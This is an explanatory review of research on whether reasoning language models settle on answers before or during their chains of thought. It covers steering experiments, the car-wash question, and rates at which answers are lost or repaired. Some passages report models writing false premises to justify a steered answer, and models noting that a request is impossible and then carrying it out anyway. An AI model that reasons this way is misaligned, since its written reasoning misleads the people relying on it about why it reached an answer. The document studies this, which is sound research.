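After the full trace, the original image raised the probability of the correct option more than it had before, but the wrong option still led, so its lead must have come mainly from the question and the written reasoning. In one example, the question asked where a plant was from the viewpoint of a person in the picture. The trace described the plant as left of some bricks from the camera's viewpoint, kept returning to "left", and ended with an option containing "front-left".

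To test whether the answer could still change, Pan and colleagues left the trace as it was and intervened only while the model wrote its answer line. They shifted some of the model's attention, which controls how strongly each earlier token affects the next one, from text related to the answer to relevant parts of the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the intervention raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while asking for the answer again from the same trace raised it by 0.4. The written text therefore seems to keep the model from correcting some wrong answers. However, more than 80% of the errors remained on every benchmark, and Pan and colleagues note that the method cannot help if the mistake lies outside the visual evidence.

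### The car question

A trick question that spread on social media in February 2026 gives a much clearer case of an answer that is wrong from the start. A person wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. They must drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the original poster tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

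Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B the question with a distance of 100 metres. The model can answer directly or, in what its developers call thinking mode, write a long trace first. Jo ran each mode with five system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Some gave the model a role, some required a four-part answer (situation, task, action and result, or STAR), and some added a user profile stating that the car was parked in the user's driveway. The table shows how often the model recommended walking in 20 sampled runs.

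| System prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Role | 90% | 90% |
| Role and STAR format | 100% | 100% |
| Role and user profile | 100% | 85% |
| Role, STAR format and user profile | 100% | 85% |

Jo also ran each combination once with greedy decoding, and the answer was to walk every time. Over all 210 runs, the answer was to walk in 194, to drive (the correct answer) in 10, and unclear in six. Extended reasoning helped, but it raised the number of correct answers only from one to nine per 100 sampled runs.

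With no system prompt and thinking on, "walk" therefore had a stability of 0.85 before the first word of reasoning. (With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.62 to 0.97.) In most of these runs, the model could reach the wrong answer without making a new error, as long as its reasoning didn't correct the answer that the question already made likely.

One trace came close to doing so. The model compared walking speed, weather and effort, and considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash. It then moved on without working out where the car was, and recommended walking in the action slot of the required format.

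Thinking appeared more helpful in Jo's first set of runs, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model recommended walking in only 45% to 95% of thinking runs, depending on the prompt. But 35 of these runs had no recommendation, and in 31 of those 35 the limit had cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning. When Jo repeated the runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

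This result comes from one question and one small model, and it depends heavily on both. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same question. With only the STAR format as its instructions, Sonnet correctly said to drive in all 100 runs of a repeat test, whereas Qwen3-8B failed completely with that format. When the format was part of a longer prompt like those used in real products, Sonnet answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

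Jo also tried to read the answer from Qwen3-8B's activations, using a second language model trained to answer questions about them. When asked whether Qwen3-8B was going to say "walk" or "drive", the second model answered "walk" for only 17% of activations from unrelated prompts. For activations from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" for 10 of 16 traces that went on to recommend walking and five of six that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is Qwen3-8B's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it late.

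The evidence for this is weak. At the start of the response, the reader output "walk" for 6 of the 16, a difference from 17% that could easily be due to chance. It also gave the wrong answer for nearly all the traces that ended in "drive", so it may have detected the question's subject, a short trip, rather than the model's decision. Its output also depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the activations included the written recommendation, an open question about the model's answer produced "walk" in 2 of 16 cases, while a choice between walking and driving produced it in 11. Jo describes these results as preliminary.

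### Steering the answer

Predicting the final answer from early activations cannot show whether the early state affects that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* by changing activations while the model reasoned. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, the order of objects, the plausibility of sentences about sports, and the acceptability of social behaviour. The prompts included four worked examples with short chains of thought.

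Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged these separately over training questions that the model went on to answer with yes and with no, and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

On new questions, the alignment between the activations at the same token and the direction w predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. On the ordering puzzles, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88, probably because models usually needed the reasoning to solve them.

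To steer the model, they took questions it had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to the activations x_t at every token after the prompt:

x̃_t = x_t + αw

A negative α pushes the model towards no and a positive one towards yes. Strong enough pushes flipped more than half of the answers. As a control, Cox and colleagues added a random vector of the same length at right angles to w. In the smaller models, this also flipped up to about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would. The difference between w and the random vector was clearest in the two largest models, where the random vector had less effect.

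They then had another model, GPT-5-mini, label the reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers. In a random sample of 200, it gave these labels:

| | Conclusion follows from the premises | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

In 47 cases, the model wrote something false that supported the steered answer. In one question, the golfer Mel had finished above Ada. The steered model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada had come first. In 40 cases, the premises were true but did not support the conclusion. One steered model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, repeated this, and then declared it implausible.

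The resulting reasoning was most often both false and illogical, and this became more common as the push grew stronger. Much of the effect may therefore come from general damage to the model. The labels were also somewhat unreliable, since GPT-5-mini gave the same label on a second pass in 81.5% of cases.

Cox and colleagues conclude that these models often decide before they reason. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they changed the activations at every token of the reasoning and the answer, not only before the reasoning. It shows that a direction detectable before the reasoning can control the answer if the activations are shifted along it throughout. Changing the activations only at the last token before the reasoning would better test whether the early state itself determines the answer.

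The same method had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. Its answers were harder to predict from activations before the reasoning on every task except anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written trace. If so, results from short chains of thought may be weak evidence about how firmly reasoning models commit to an answer early on.

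### Why a wrong answer can take hold early

A trace may lean towards a wrong answer from its first lines for at least three reasons. The model may have already chosen the answer and be writing a justification for it. It may have misread the question and then reached its answer by reasoning from the misreading. Or the question may have a wrong answer so attractive that most lines of reasoning lead to it.

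All of these accounts fit the car question. The remarks about weather and effort could be a defence of a choice already made, or a sensible answer to the wrong question of how best to get to a place 100 metres away. A short distance may also be so strongly associated with walking that nothing else in the prompt outweighs the association. Counting how many runs end in "walk" cannot distinguish between these accounts.

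The best direct evidence on this question is for the attractive answer. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B, choose between walking and driving to a car wash without any reasoning. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking for all six wordings of the question. When the researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, these six models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A model that applied the rule that the car has to be at the car wash would prefer driving at every distance. The six models' preferences followed nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is the right thing to consider.

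Mentioning a car wash instead of a coffee shop moved every model towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which at short distances was usually too small to change the answer. This counts against the simplest version of the misreading account, in which the models treat the question as an ordinary trip. They seem to consider the car but give it too little weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that got the question right, was almost as sensitive to distance as the others, but it started with a weaker preference for walking, so a similar shift was enough to change its answer.

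Misleading cues also affect answers to other questions. When Li and colleagues weakened the misleading cue in 19 problems from a wider everyday set, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3%. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite a calculation. Models were misled more often when a request contained more numbers, and even the best of 12 models avoided the error only 54.8% of the time. That result overstates how common the problem is, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already failed. Li and colleagues did not select their wider set this way, and 14 models averaged 84.2% on it. The average was only 61.5% on problems where an object had to be present, as in the car question.

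An attractive wrong answer could explain why a model repeats the same mistake, as in Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, but not what the reasoning does once the model leans towards that answer.

An early misreading is more plausible when the model did not favour the wrong answer beforehand. In Pan and colleagues' averages, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning and fell behind in the first quarter, which suggests that the opening of the trace caused some of the errors. In *AbductionBench*, wrong traces contained more unresolved contradictions than correct ones from the first steps, before the model had settled on a hypothesis. Such early problems can lead to a wrong answer much later without making it certain at the time. Iwase and colleagues also cite a test of seven ways to disturb a trace, in which early disturbances did more damage than late ones.

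Misreadings are common in wrong traces. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of a problem through long traces, describes one group of failures in which about four in five traces contained a misread clue or starting state. The rest of the reasoning could still look sound. But misreadings were just as common in other wrong traces, so finding one does not show that it determined the answer. *ARBOR* also examined 915 wrong solutions that models submitted to the 24 Game, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24. Of these, 66% depended on an impossible earlier step, and in 67% the final step had passed a check. A model can therefore check its last step and still keep an earlier error.

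When a model has the relevant fact and ignores it, the most natural reading is that its reasoning justifies an answer it had already settled on. In Wu and colleagues' test, between 13% and 44% of each model's responses pointed out the problem and then carried out the impossible request anyway. Because these responses stated the problem, a misreading cannot explain them, but a tendency to comply with users could, even if the model had not settled on an answer in advance. Wu and colleagues also found that models could often supply the missing fact when asked about it separately, so ignorance was not usually the cause.

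The invented premises in Cox and colleagues' study show what justification might look like, but they come from answers the researchers deliberately made wrong. A natural error can produce the same text for a different reason. If a model accidentally reverses the order of two golfers, it will also conclude that the wrong one came first, and the trace will look exactly like one written to defend that conclusion.

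## Whether models leave an early answer

An early wrong answer is a conviction in a strong sense only if the model keeps it through further reasoning and attempts to change it. The models tested so far usually keep right answers as they reason further, but they change early wrong answers much more often. A mistake is harder to change when it comes with a worked solution.

### Two probabilities at the same point

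*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) separates two quantities at each point t of a trace, which it calls the commitment and the verdict. The commitment, π_t, is the probability that a forced answer is correct. The verdict, Φ_t, is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues, which is the same as the potential. Because the commitment measures correctness, it is near zero for a model firmly settled on a mistake.

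Stopping improves accuracy exactly when π_t, the chance that a forced answer is correct, is larger than Φ_t, the chance that the trace ends correctly. For example, if two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, stopping helps the one whose forced answer has a 75% chance of being right and hurts the one whose forced answer has a 25% chance.

The potential alone cannot show whether further reasoning does harm. As in the proof about stability curves, its average over everything the model might write next equals its current value, so it already allows for any right answers the model will lose later. Forced accuracy can drift in either direction. If b_s is its expected change at step s, then:

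π_t − Φ_t = −E[Σ b_s | text so far]

The sum runs from t to the end of the trace. If a forced answer is right with probability 0.9 and the potential is 0.7, the remaining reasoning will lower the probability of a right answer by 20 percentage points on average.

### Traces that lose a right answer

To count such losses, Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B eight times on each of 367 harder MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They forced an answer every 512 tokens without changing the trace. They counted a trace as right early if any forced answer up to token 2,048 was correct.

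| | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right early | 1,989 | 100 |
| Not right early | 249 | 598 |

The 100 traces that were right early and wrong at the end make up 3.4% of all 2,936, or 4.8% of the 2,089 that were right early. The count depends slightly on how often the researchers force an answer. In a separate set of 240 traces, they found five such cases when they forced one every 512 tokens and seven when they forced one every 256.

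Zhou and colleagues resampled traces to estimate how likely they were to lose a correct early answer, since counting final outcomes doesn't show this. They took every trace from an earlier run that was right early, whatever its outcome, and went back to its first correct forced answer. They drew four new continuations from each of these 379 points, and 96.4% ended correctly. All four were correct at 348 points, and all four were wrong at only three.

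At the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations ended correctly. In a separate test with eight continuations per point, at least six continuations kept the right answer at six of these points, so the original traces probably lost it by chance. At the other six points, at most two continuations kept it, so the original traces were probably heading for a wrong answer even though the forced answer was right.

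Losses also cluster by problem. Ten of the 367 problems produced 40 of the 100 losses, and on five problems the model lost a right answer in at least five of its eight runs.

### Inserting a wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues then tried to make the model abandon its correct answer. At 90 of the 379 points, they added a remark, written in the model's own voice, that it had found an error and the correct answer should be W. W was the model's most frequent wrong answer on that problem at 60 of these points, and the correct answer plus one at the other 30. They also tested a vaguer remark at 96 points, saying that an earlier step was mistaken without giving a new answer.

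| Points in the trace | Forced answer right | Continuations that end right |
|---|---|---|
| 90 points, nothing added | 100% | 94.4% |
| Same 90 points, W added | 32.2% | 93.6% |
| 96 points, nothing added | 100% | 94.8% |
| Same 96 points, vague doubt added | 91.7% | 95.8% |

When forced to answer immediately after the insertion, the model gave W in 64.4% of cases. But when it could continue, only 5.0% of continuations ended at W, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Some of those continuations might have ended at W even without the insertion, since W was usually the model's most common wrong answer.

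Someone who saw only the forced answers would conclude that the model had adopted the wrong answer, and an early-stopping rule might have returned it, even though the continuations showed no sign of a change. The 12 points above show the opposite mismatch: the forced answers were all right, but the continuations failed about half the time. The immediate and eventual answers therefore have to be measured separately.

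The result shows that inserting a wrong answer without supporting reasoning is not enough to make a model keep it. It is weaker evidence about mistakes that a model reasons its way into, because the text before the insertion was already good enough to support the right answer. Zhou and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which a correct answer is inserted into a trace that was heading for a wrong one.

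### Errors in the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* when the error came with a complete solution. They took the summary that a model writes after solving an AIME problem, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. For example, one altered solution ended with 100 + 13 = 103. The trace then continued from the word "Alternatively".

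| Model | Accuracy after the correct solution | Accuracy after the altered solution | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
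| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100% | 78.7% | 21.3 |

Zhou and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell by 31 points here, compared with 0.8 after their bare claim. The harder problems may explain part of the difference, but a finished solution also gives a model less reason to redo the work. The larger models usually recovered, though even the largest failed about a fifth of the time, when repeating one sum would sometimes have exposed the error. Liao and colleagues don't report how many of the failures ended at the altered answer, so the table gives only an upper limit on how often the models adopted it.

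Their other main experiment used the models' own first steps. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions and kept the mixed problems, 38 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 37 for Qwen3-8B. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and classed it as correct if the model gave a correct answer when forced to answer at that point. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

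| Share of the model's runs that end right | DeepSeek 7B, first step correct | DeepSeek 7B, first step incorrect | Qwen3-8B, first step correct | Qwen3-8B, first step incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 56.7% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| 33% to 67% | 80.2% | 43.9% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Above 67% | 97.2% | 63.9% | 89.8% | 84.9% |
| All mixed problems | 79.7% | 39.7% | 68.5% | 56.7% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the 40-point gap for the DeepSeek model, whose first step clearly predicts the outcome. For Qwen3-8B, the gap is 12 points overall but only about 5 among questions of similar difficulty, so the first step barely predicts the outcome. More than half of the overall gap arises because correct first steps are more common on easier questions.

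An "incorrect" first step may also contain no error, because the model may not have reached an answer yet. In the example Liao and colleagues give, the problem is to colour the sides of a two-by-two grid of squares, and the first step describes the grid and considers possible methods. They mark the claim that each corner square has two shared sides and two outer ones as a mistake, but it is true.

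An early version of the paper included a more direct test, using 53 contest questions, each paired with a bad first step. Liao and colleagues selected first steps from which two DeepSeek models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had both failed to recover. They then compared eight models' accuracy with and without the bad step. Seven lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six questions, and Qwen3-235B-A22B lost nothing. The questions were hard, with a best score of 47.2%, so many of the failures would have happened without the bad step.

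### Fragile correctness

A forum post from July 2026, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, looks for "fragile correctness", a hypothetical state in which a model favours the right answer but further reasoning can lead it away. The post tracks the forced answers of Gemma 4 12B on 1,198 multiple-choice questions. On 179 of them (14.9%), the model gave the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. The rate was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on GPQA-Diamond.

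Guessing could produce many of these losses, as the post acknowledges. A model that guessed independently at three points on a four-option question would pick the right option at least once 58% of the time. The higher rate on GPQA-Diamond fits this explanation, because its questions are harder and have fewer options than many in MMLU-Pro.

The post tests whether the losses were random by rerunning the affected questions and comparing them with two control groups, questions the model got right and questions on which it was stably wrong. The model lost the right answer again in 46.8% of the reruns, far more often than in either control group. In about a quarter, it had given the right answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it, which makes random guessing less likely in those cases.

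These reruns started from the question, so they show that some questions repeatedly cause losses, but they don't show that the model was in a fragile state at a particular point. A commenter suggested keeping the text up to the right answer and sampling continuations from there. The post's author replied that a lucky guess would look the same in that test.

Zhou and colleagues also sampled the forced answer 16 times at each of the 12 points whose traces had ended wrong. At the six points where continuations mostly kept the right answer, at least 94% of the samples were right. At five of the six points where continuations mostly lost it, only 38% to 81% were right, so the model had only weakly favoured the right answer. The sixth is the best candidate for real fragile correctness, because all 16 forced answers were right but only one of eight continuations was. Twelve points are too few to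 say how common such cases are.

The post also describes linear probes trained on Gemma's activations to predict a loss before it happens. The training data had 13,500 points from 1,500 traces, and only 1,085 of the points (8%) preceded a loss. The probe for any future change of answer was the most accurate, but the one for losses was the most useful for deciding when to stop. On the questions with losses, stopping when this probe predicted one increased accuracy by at most 5.2%, and by at most 8.3% on a narrower group of them. Both figures are for the model's best layer, on questions chosen because continuing had done harm. On ordinary questions, the same rule could also stop traces before they reached the right answer.

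### How often reasoning repairs and destroys answers

The share of early wrong answers that get repaired should be compared with the share of early right answers that get lost, not with the share of all traces that lose a right answer. The first four rows below are derived from Zhou and colleagues' counts on MATH-500, and the last two from Liao and colleagues' experiment with first steps on mixed AIME problems.

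| Model | Right early, wrong at the end | Not right early, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4.8% (100 of 2,089) | 29.4% (249 of 847) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.2% (11 of 264) | 33.0% (34 of 103) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.1% (8 of 260) | 34.6% (37 of 107) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2.9% (8 of 280) | 35.6% (31 of 87) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20.3% | 39.7% |
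| Qwen3-8B | 31.5% | 56.7% |

Repair is more common than loss in every row. The loss rates are much higher in the last two rows, partly because mixed problems exclude the questions a model always gets right. The Gemma figure of 14.9% is not in the table because it is a share of all questions, including those the model never got right.

A related pattern appears when one model reads another's reasoning. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a model called Jev answered questions first without any reasoning and then with the last part of a different model's completed trace. With the trace, Jev's answer changed from wrong to right in 14.4% of all cases and from right to wrong in 5.2%. Jev was right 66.7% of the time without the trace, so it corrected about 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned about 8% of its right ones.

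By this measure, early right answers are more stable than early wrong ones. But the first four rows pool different problems, so the early wrong answers come mostly from harder questions. Many early wrong answers are also placeholders or intermediate results, like the abandoned agreements in Mo and colleagues' traces that were replaced by correct answers. These are easier to replace than mistaken conclusions. On the other hand, the 598 traces that were wrong throughout the early part and at the end may have moved between several wrong answers, so they may not all be cases of settling on one answer early.

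### Giving a model more time

Even when repair is much more likely than loss, more reasoning can lower accuracy if most answers are already right. Let a be the share of answers that are currently right, ρ the repair rate and λ the loss rate. Continuing raises accuracy when:

(1 − a)·ρ > a·λ, or a < ρ/(ρ + λ)

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 0.294/(0.294 + 0.048), or about 86%. Only 71% of its traces were right early, so continuing helped on average. If the rates stayed the same, continuing would hurt on a set of easy questions where 95% of early answers were right. But the rates would probably differ on easier questions, so this is only a rough guide.

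Zhou and colleagues also ran new traces from this model with a limit of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 80.9%, while the share of traces that lost an early right answer rose only slightly, from 2.5% to 3.3%.

This seems to conflict with reports that accuracy falls as traces get longer. These reports often include only the traces still running at each length. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In Zhou and colleagues' main run, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between tokens 2,048 and 4,096. The change in which traces were still running accounts for a 16.8-point drop, while accuracy among the traces that kept going rose by 8.5 points.

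This explanation does not cover every report of harm. The forum post begins with results from Anthropic's system cards, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro at its maximum thinking setting than at the next setting down. Each score is an average over the whole benchmark, so the decline cannot be the result of unfinished traces dropping out of the group. Zhou and colleagues studied only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and losses may be more common in long programming tasks.

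Stopping earlier could improve accuracy only slightly in this setting. A simulated perfect rule, with access to the correct answer, stopped at the first checkpoint where the model gave that answer. This raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, or two more correct traces in each case. It also saved 39% of the tokens. None of the practical rules tested improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

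When a trace begins badly, starting a new one may be a better use of computation than giving it more time. Liao and colleagues generated the first 512 tokens of 64 traces, had a separate model score these openings, and finished only the best 16. Across six models, a majority vote over those 16 was about as accurate as a vote over all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. A vote over 16 unselected traces was 1.7 to 2.5 points less accurate than the full vote. They did not test whether more time would have repaired the discarded traces.
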